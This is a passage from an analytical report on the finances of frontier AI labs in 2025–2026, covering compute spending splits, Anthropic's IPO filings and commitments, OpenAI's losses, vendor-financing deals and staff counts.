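The R&D totals have problems too. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside computing providers, not hardware the company owns, so its true share for final runs is probably below 12.3%. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million over twelve months, while a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct, the twelve-month total was higher and the 22.6% share is too high.

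Even with these uncertainties, the estimates still indicate that final training runs account for less than half of spending on R&D compute. For them to make up half, the estimated share would have to be too low by a factor of more than two for MiniMax, four for Z.ai and five for OpenAI, and most of the known errors make the estimates too high. These are shares of spending, not of computation performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while researchers wait, debug or restart failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

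The ratio of total R&D spending to inference spending varies much more. The table combines the 2024 figures for OpenAI with Epoch AI's breakdown for the other three companies, in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | R&D compute | Inference | R&D compute per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 5,000 | 1,800 | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | $1.50 |
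| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | $20 |

A lab with few customers is mostly a research organization, and Z.ai was close to that. As a lab gains customers, it spends more on inference to serve them. This spending is close to an ordinary cost of goods because it meets current demand. Spending on R&D compute is a better measure of a lab's bet on the future, so growth in total spending is weaker evidence of such a bet if most of the growth is inference.

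### What followers can skip

If final training runs account for only a tenth of spending on R&D compute, a rival who already knew what worked could in principle reach the same result for a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 paid for many failed experiments that a follower doesn't have to repeat. The follower can read the leader's papers, pick up rumors, study how the leader's models behave, or train its own model on their answers (distillation). Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps too.

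Denain and Wu predict from this that companies behind the frontier should spend less on exploration, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has also accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai may have distilled Claude too, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It covers only three companies, and the error bars are wide.

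The prediction is also an imperfect test of the idea. A follower that copies well might use the savings to run more experiments of its own, and its share for final runs would then match the leader's. The total R&D compute each company needs to reach a given level of capability matters more. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about 7% of what OpenAI did, but that comparison is not conclusive either, because the companies' models were not equally capable.

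Still, the split weakens the common inference that a capability costs whatever the first lab paid for it. A leader's R&D spending is the cost of getting there first. If the knowledge leaks, another lab can get there a few months later for far less.

### Anthropic's results for 2026

Anthropic's first filing covered the first half of 2026. Revenue rose to $16.286 billion from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure expenses rose to $8.945 billion from $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when compute expenses were $9.863 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

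| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The last row shows revenue divided by compute cost, a ratio that Anthropic calls compute efficiency. It was only 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, so compute alone cost more than customers paid. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice the compute cost. The ratio then fell in the third quarter, when compute took 58% of revenue (a figure from the filing, cited in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), up from about 48% in the second.

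Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. The short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic does not state how much extra it paid, but if the short-term compute cost just 13% more than the same capacity under a long contract, the difference would account for the entire $567 million loss.

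Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to about 1.78, assuming customers had bought just as much at the old prices, so most of the decline came from higher costs. Part of the jump in spending bought no additional computing, which matters when using the accounts as evidence of effort.

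Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half made headlines, but very little of it came from running the company. The operating loss was $0.7 billion. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments added $72.4 billion, and other items outside operations made up the remaining $7.7 billion or so. If a lab borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the notes are worth about $3 billion. The lab records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nobody anything.

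The third quarter repeated the pattern. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, lists a net loss of $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluations. Over nine months the net loss reached $104 billion. Unlike an ordinary loss, a loss of this kind grows when investors value the company more highly. Existing shareholders do give up a valuable part of the company to the noteholders, but Anthropic did not spend $104 billion.

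Cash flow is a much better guide to spending here. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on long-term assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Over nine months, operating cash flow was $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of about $2 billion a year earlier. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned over its history.

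Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which was $4.1 billion for the nine months. The adjustment leaves out pay in shares, the non-cash donations and the cost of legal settlements, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Technology companies commonly leave out share-based pay, but it is a real cost to the other shareholders. Readers also need the operating loss of $1.26 billion to judge whether the business covers its costs.

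Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million over six months in which its compute bill was almost $9 billion, because it rented nearly all of its hardware. Tully reports that it is now starting to buy some of its own chips and put them in data centers that other companies operate. Anthropic will pay for these chips when it buys them but record the expense gradually over their life, so the compute line will understate current spending in any year when it buys a lot of hardware.

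The $9.9 billion compute line for the third quarter combines research with serving users. Sacra warns that revenue per dollar of compute therefore cannot show the profit on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split from press reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI took the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, to be spending on inference. On that assumption, R&D was about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending.

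The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is a possible clue to how Anthropic split its compute spending in 2026. If that is a gross margin for the whole business, serving customers took 15% of revenue, or about $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. The other $6.5 billion of compute spending, or 73%, would have gone mostly to R&D. The compute total is solid, but this split is a guess, because the margin could apply to only one product or leave out people who use Claude for free. Either would change the split a lot.

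### How earlier figures compare with the filings

Readers can use the filings to check what people believed about Anthropic before it published anything. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from public reporting, collected figures that Anthropic had given investors and that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. Bloomberg published third-quarter figures before the amendment came out, and Mowshowitz quotes them.

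| Figure | Before the filing | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion (projected) | $11.6 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million (projected) | $974 million |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% | 15% |

Revenue was close to the projection every time, but profit was much further off because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In the second quarter, revenue beat its projection by 6% and operating profit beat its projection by 74%. Leaked revenue and cost figures are therefore far more reliable than the profit calculated from them.

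Anthropic's filings are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including both R&D and inference. The filings show that it spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months, including about $2.0 billion in the third quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent about $3.4 billion. If spending rose steadily, the fourth quarter of 2025 cost between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion, which puts the year's total between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion.

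A narrower check uses the compute efficiency of 0.69 for the fourth quarter. If revenue for the year was $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI assumed, the fourth quarter brought in about $1.95 billion and compute cost about $2.8 billion. That makes $7.2 billion for 2025, so the estimate was too low by about 6%. (Part of this check depends on Epoch AI's own revenue figure, so it is not fully independent.)

Most of the credit for this good result belongs to The Information, which reported the numbers Epoch AI used. Those numbers were Anthropic's own projections from December 2025, when the year was almost over. The test shows that a well-sourced leak can be accurate, but it gives much less support to estimates that outsiders build from chips and guesses about utilization.

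A genuine leak can also mislead by covering only part of the total. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* published Anthropic's bills from Amazon's cloud, which came to $2.66 billion for January to September 2025. The filed compute expense for those months was 65% higher. The bills may still be accurate, because Anthropic also bought computing elsewhere, notably from Google. Compute cost 1.7 times Anthropic's $2.5 billion of revenue in those months, but anyone who took the Amazon bills for the total would have thought the two were about equal.

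### OpenAI's two losses

OpenAI is still private, so its annual figures are known only through leaks and the company's own remarks. These put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, its spending at about $34 billion and its total loss at $38.5 billion. The figures seem inconsistent, because the gap between revenue and spending is only about $21 billion.

The $21 billion is the operating loss. The other $17.5 billion or so came from non-operating items, which include interest, gains and losses on investments, and revaluations like Anthropic's. Only some of these items use cash, so the total loss is a poor measure of what OpenAI spent on AI. The operating loss is a better measure, although it can also include non-cash costs such as shares given to staff.

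Brockman's testimony suggests that compute made up about half of the $34 billion. If $50 billion in 2026 is triple the 2025 figure, OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated a roughly even split between R&D and inference that year, which would put each at a little over $8 billion. Spending on R&D compute would then have grown by about two thirds from 2024, while spending on inference more than quadrupled. These figures are rough because they combine testimony, leaks and an outside estimate, but they suggest that serving users accounted for most of the growth.

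OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, while Anthropic's operations brought in cash over the first nine months of the year. Their compute costs were not far apart. Anthropic's ran at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the whole year. The contrast in cash flow is mainly due to revenue, since Anthropic's customers paid for its computing and most of its other costs, while OpenAI needed outside money for much of its spending. Cash burn therefore measures how much a lab depends on investors and lenders, and is a poor guide to how hard it is trying to build better models.

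### What SpaceX's accounts show about xAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, also files public accounts, but they contain limited information about the lab. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business. In the third quarter of 2026, that business had revenue of $7.56 billion and capital expenditure of $16.44 billion.

A lot of this revenue is rent for computing capacity. SpaceX's filing shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive*. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it paid $3.75 billion, about half of the AI segment's revenue. The segment's profit therefore comes partly from renting computing capacity to one of xAI's competitors.

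The $16.44 billion of capital expenditure is also an unclear measure of what xAI spends on its models, because some of the new hardware will train and run Grok and some will serve Anthropic and other customers. It doesn't show that xAI is making a larger effort than Anthropic, which reported $9.9 billion of compute expense, because SpaceX bought assets that will last for years, while Anthropic mostly paid for one quarter's use. Spread over four years, SpaceX's purchases would add only about $1 billion to each quarter's expenses, and the true figure would be lower because buildings last longer than chips. The accounts are good evidence that SpaceX is investing heavily in AI computing, but they reveal little about what its lab spends on research.

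### How fast compute spending is growing

According to an estimate by You, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $28.7 billion. That is 66 times the 2023 figure, or almost exactly fourfold growth a year on average.

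OpenAI spent about $7 billion in 2024 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, which implies growth of about 2.7 times a year. That is a little below You's figure, but the 2024 figure depends on Epoch AI's guess about amortization. A guess that produced a lower 2024 figure would put the growth rate closer to 3 times a year.

Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown faster than its average rate. The company spent 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and 4.8 times as much in the third quarter. Some of that acceleration reflects the expensive short-term contracts, so its computing capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending. Over a longer period, spending growth understates the growth in capacity, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

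Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its compute spending, reaching 12 times the previous year's level in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the company had spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue, and investors had to make up the difference. Now it spent 58 cents, so revenue more than covered the compute bill even though the bill had grown.

Anthropic's compute spending cannot keep growing 4 times a year for long. From an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, it would reach about $630 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. But the contracts that Anthropic has already signed would cover most of the increase for one more year. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, according to 吕. Compute cost about $21.6 billion in the previous twelve months, including an estimated $2.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Four times that would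 be about $86 billion, so Anthropic would need roughly $17 billion of computing beyond those contracts. That is less than a year of short-term compute at the third quarter's rate of $5.0 billion a quarter.

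## Investment in labs and their promises to buy computing

Anthropic's revenue now covers its computing costs, but it has signed contracts to buy computing worth many times its annual revenue. OpenAI still needs outside money for much of its current spending. Some of the largest investors in both labs also sell them computing, which makes it harder to tell how much they invest because they expect AI to succeed and how much to win the labs as customers.

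### From announcement to cash

An investor can announce a non-binding plan to invest, sign an agreement to pay once the lab meets a condition such as a revenue target, or actually pay. Headlines tend to use the largest number available, but a lab can only spend money it has received.

OpenAI's best-known corporate investors differ a lot in how firm their commitments have been. Microsoft began investing in 2019, and its quarterly report for September 2025 listed $13 billion of funding commitments, of which it had paid $11.6 billion. That month, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By November, Nvidia was warning its shareholders that the two companies might never sign a final agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia promised $30 billion instead, as part of a $110 billion funding round. Amazon's share of that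 round was $50 billion, but $35 billion of it depended on conditions.

Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest backers. It had invested $8 billion by April 2026, when it committed up to $25 billion more, according to the investment firm inter.capital. Of that, $5 billion came upfront and the rest depends on milestones. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The public copies of these agreements black out Google's revenue targets and the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's payments, so outsiders can't judge how likely either company is to pay.

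Conditions also change what an investment indicates. If Google pays only after Anthropic's revenue reaches a target, it risks much less than an investor who pays up front.

The same money can also appear in two announcements. Anthropic's Series H funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to an announcement by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. If this was the $65 billion round that Tully dates to late May 2026, almost a quarter of it had already been announced. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which profit when labs buy more hardware, also invested. But many of the other investors, such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, manage other people's savings and don't sell chips.

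### Money from the stock market

In November 2026, Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record for the largest in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50. A few days earlier, Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64.35 billion, alongside a separate placement of $26 billion. The final figures imply that investors bought about 980 million shares, 19% more than planned, at a price above the top of the range.

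At that price the whole company was worth about $2 trillion. Buyers in the offering paid for only roughly one-twentieth of the shares, and the $2 trillion figure applies the price they paid to all of them. The offering itself brought the company at most $81.3 billion. It may have brought in less, because the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares and keep the proceeds.

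Anthropic's public offering is still the best evidence so far of outside confidence in a lab, because most people who buy shares on a stock exchange have no computing to sell. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors.

### How investors report their stakes

Microsoft and Amazon have reported their stakes in the labs in ways that can give opposite impressions. Microsoft has used the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profits or losses. OpenAI's losses lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In October 2025, after OpenAI reorganized its ownership, Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. That was more than ten times what it had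 paid in, although its accounts had shown repeated losses on the investment.

Amazon instead records changes in the estimated value of its Anthropic investment. It booked a gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon made more from its Anthropic stake than from advertising in one quarter of that half-year. These gains brought in no cash. Amazon's profit rose because other investors were willing to pay more for Anthropic, and it would fall if they were willing to pay less.

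Valuations of this kind leave a lot of room for judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found a $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes. That difference is nearly as large as Amazon's first-quarter gain.

The filings are hard to match in other ways too. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both sides name the tie in only four of the 18. Akamai, for instance, names Anthropic as a customer that has committed about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

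### A supplier that accepts notes for rent

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that buys its products. Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which supplies it with Google's AI chips, is an unusually clear example because Anthropic had to publish the contract.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases chip equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Under the agreement, which took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover these fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The contract doesn't allow Anthropic to receive the borrowed money as cash, so the notes can pay only for Broadcom's equipment.

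Suppose the fee for one quarter is $1 billion. Anthropic settles it by giving Broadcom a $1 billion note instead of cash. The note carries 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter rather than paid in cash. The debt would grow to $1.09 billion after one year and, if Anthropic left it outstanding, to $1.56 billion after five. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%, which would bring the debt to $1.90 billion after five years.

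In the meantime, Broadcom records Anthropic as a paying customer but receives no cash from it. Anthropic can use the chips, but any rent it pays this way won't appear in its cash flow, which is otherwise a good guide to what a lab spends. The notes could cover about a quarter of Anthropic's $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, if all of them went toward those leases.

### Inflated demand or ordinary finance

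Regulators examined such arrangements well before the Broadcom agreement. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had used its legal powers to demand information from all five companies. Its staff found that some of the agreements required the lab to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services. They also warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a lab to change providers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that other firms lacked. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

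Labs now promise to spend far more with their computing suppliers than those suppliers invest in them. Anthropic committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, while Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing worth more than $20 billion. Even if Anthropic meets every milestone for Amazon's investment and spends all of that money with Amazon, it will need other funding for more than three-quarters of its commitment.

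Critics can still argue that these deals inflate demand. A supplier's investment lets a lab order more than it otherwise could. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's contract alone at about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. Such orders make the supplier look more successful, which supports its share price and makes it easier to raise money and invest in the lab again. Gains on the lab's shares also add to the supplier's profit. If the lab then runs short of customers, the supplier can lose its orders, its investment and its reported gains at the same time. Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent billions to young phone companies so that they could buy equipment, then lost much of the money when those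 companies failed.

On the other hand, car makers lend to drivers and aircraft makers help airlines buy planes, and few people call those sales fake. Such a loan creates false demand only if the customer has no real use for the product or no prospect of paying for it. Anthropic seems to have had a use for all the computing it could get, because it bought $5.0 billion of it at high short-term prices in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers also paid it far more that quarter than it spent on computing.

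Interest rates offer a better test than analogies. Epoch AI examined the $34.5 billion loan behind Anthropic's separate five-year lease of Google chip racks, which Broadcom partly guarantees. The lenders accepted three levels of risk:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Yes, within limits |
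| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes, within limits |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders, outsiders who are repaid last and have no promise from Broadcom, asked for 8.5%. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% on its own notes, so the notes look more like a loan on market terms than a hidden discount to win an order, as they would at 3%. The comparison is rough, because the B lenders have a claim on the racks and some of the suppliers' agreements with Anthropic allow conversion into shares at undisclosed prices.

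The table also shows how much Anthropic still relies on the credit of its supplier, Broadcom. Only 13% of the money came from outside lenders without Broadcom's support. The interest rate on the A2 part was 2.75 percentage points lower, which saves up to $660 million a year once the lenders have paid out the full $24 billion. Epoch AI notes that part of this saving arises because A2 is ahead in the queue for repayment, so Broadcom's promise is worth less than the full saving.

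Ordinary vendor finance is the better description of how Anthropic funds the computing it uses today. The description fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI pays for more of its computing with investors' money. The contracts that fall due around 2030 are harder to classify for either lab, because they depend on customers who have not yet signed up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of Anthropic's bills are fixed.

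### Why Anthropic's total kept rising

Between late September and mid-November 2026, the published total of Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion:

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | $518 billion | Agreements with six suppliers, in a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| October 27 | $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts in the public prospectus |
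| October 28 | About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all compute commitments |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed in October |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

Anthropic did not sign $383 billion of contracts in six weeks. Most of the increase came from counting more kinds of promises.

The first total comes from a Reuters article, republished as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It is the easiest to take apart, because the article gives an amount for each supplier:

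| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay for any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
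| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

These amounts add up to $518 billion. The four suppliers that Anthropic cannot easily leave account for $414 billion, which matches its statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The total was reported as "at least" $518 billion, but it includes the most that Anthropic might pay xAI. The $1.25-billion-a-month contract with SpaceX, for example, could be worth $45 billion by May 2029, but Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, so its firm obligation at any time is only about $3.75 billion.

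A month later, Tully counted $630 billion in the public prospectus, 70% of which could not be cancelled. Forlini had taken a figure of up to $567 billion from the same document a day earlier, so at least that difference did not come from new contracts. Since the draft, Anthropic's minimum payments had risen to $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $114.5 billion for Google. These increases added about $17 billion in firm obligations, while the headline total grew by $112 billion. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from the seventh contract and from deals that are easier to cancel.

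The next jump, to $895.4 billion, also came mainly from a change in what was counted. The October prospectus left the overall total blank, and the amendment a week later filled it in. The new figure covers data center leases and long-term power supply as well as contracts for chips and cloud services. Some of the increase was real growth, since Google's minimum rose by another $6.8 billion that week, according to Rijo. The further rise to $900.9 billion used a comparable measure, so it probably reflects new or larger contracts.

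The main increase came earlier, in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in those six months, while leases that had been signed but had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. Agreements after June 30 added about $245 billion. Together with the two midyear totals, they come to about $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's $800 billion, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap. The title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the same surge.

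Anthropic expects to use a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but does not include this estimate in its table of obligations. Adding it to the largest total would bring that total above $1 trillion without any new contracts.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The other half is due from 2031 to 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year, payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year through 2045. The later payments are smaller partly because the Broadcom equipment leases last five years, while some power and data center contracts last 20.

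Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. It could pay the first year's $70.7 billion from the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, before the share sale, but its ability to make later payments depends on growth.

At least $437 billion of the total looks very hard for Anthropic to get out of. This consists of $276.2 billion in early November minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases. If Anthropic uses less than its minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Microsoft's contract is slightly looser, because Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and Microsoft has told investors that some of the chips it rents are arriving late. The amount Anthropic can't cancel is probably higher, since some of the 20-year contracts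 also require payment for unused capacity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company accepts such terms because it has to arrange computing years before it knows what the computing will earn. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Most of the contracts were signed after that remark, so it is only partly reassuring about them.

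### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI's best-known totals are plans, which makes them easier to change. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. The following February, OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030. According to Stan, a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The last two figures may cover different categories, so it is unclear how much of the roughly $256 billion difference is new computing.

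Under the July plan, OpenAI would have to spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030 if it spends $50 billion in 2026. The same presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 77% a year from about $36 billion in 2026. The forecast of total cash burn for the period fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July.

OpenAI's $856 billion is not directly comparable with the $451.6 billion that Anthropic owes by the end of 2030, because OpenAI's figure includes computing that it hopes to buy, while Anthropic's includes only signed contracts. Anthropic will probably buy more than it has signed for so far, and OpenAI can abandon part of its plan without breaking any contract.

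### Who uses what the cloud companies build

The companies that build most of the data centers spend much more each year than the labs. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. Epoch AI reported slightly slower growth, 70%, for the large cloud companies in 2025.

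By May 2026, capital expenditure was consuming most of the leading builders' operating profits, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Alphabet has since sold both stock and debt. Other construction doesn't appear in these companies' capital expenditure. For example, five data centers for Anthropic rely on about $15.2 billion of debt that separate project companies raised before building began. Fluidstack, a data center company, rents the sites for Anthropic's use. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, but it records none of the construction as its own spending. Despite Google's promise, lenders asked for 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner in New York.

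The bigger problem with using capital expenditure as evidence is that the frontier labs probably use less than half of the computing it buys. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their frontier labs shared it with cloud customers and with the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI guessed that each lab had about half of its parent's compute, or roughly 15% of the world total for the two combined.

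These estimates are tentative because Epoch AI worked from chip sales and had to guess how long new chips sit in warehouses or half-finished buildings. Assuming a three-month delay, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. A six-month delay lowers that to about 12 million, which would make the labs' share a third larger.

The labs also take a larger share of new capacity than of existing capacity, because their compute is growing faster than the world total. Suppose the five labs start the year with 40% of the world's compute and quadruple it, as OpenAI did in 2025, while the world total triples. If the world starts with 100 units, the labs go from 40 to 160 while the total goes from 100 to 300, so the labs take 120 of the 200 new units, or 60%. If they use half of those for research and training and the rest to serve customers, about 30% of the new capacity goes to developing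 frontier models. On these assumptions, only about $220 billion of the $740 billion would go to frontier development, and less if part of the money bought things other than AI computing, such as Amazon's warehouses.

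## Counting researchers and what they are paid

Labs spend much less on payroll than on computing, but experienced researchers are scarce. Analysts therefore treat the size of a lab's staff, and the pay it offers individual researchers, as further evidence of how much the lab expects from AI.

### Where headcounts come from

The most reliable headcounts come from companies' legal filings. Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Private labs occasionally state a number publicly or give one to a journalist. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023.

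Market research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell headcount estimates for thousands of companies. They don't fully explain their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading the news. Job advertisements show whom a lab wants to hire, but one advertisement can lead to several hires or to none. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

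Sources can disagree widely about how many people a lab employs. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) relied mainly on market research firms and put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in September 2025. Epoch AI uses press reports, whose figures for OpenAI have been about half as high since the end of 2023. Before that, the two kinds of source roughly agreed. Heninger and Kidd could not explain the gap, but noted that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had cautioned against the higher numbers.

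Counts based on online profiles can include contractors who name the lab as their employer and people who left without updating their page. Press reports can be too low when a journalist repeats a number that is several months old for a company whose staff doubles in a year. Neither problem obviously explains a twofold difference. The lower figure for OpenAI seems more likely to be right, because Brown works there and The Wall Street Journal also put the staff at roughly 4,000 in December 2025.

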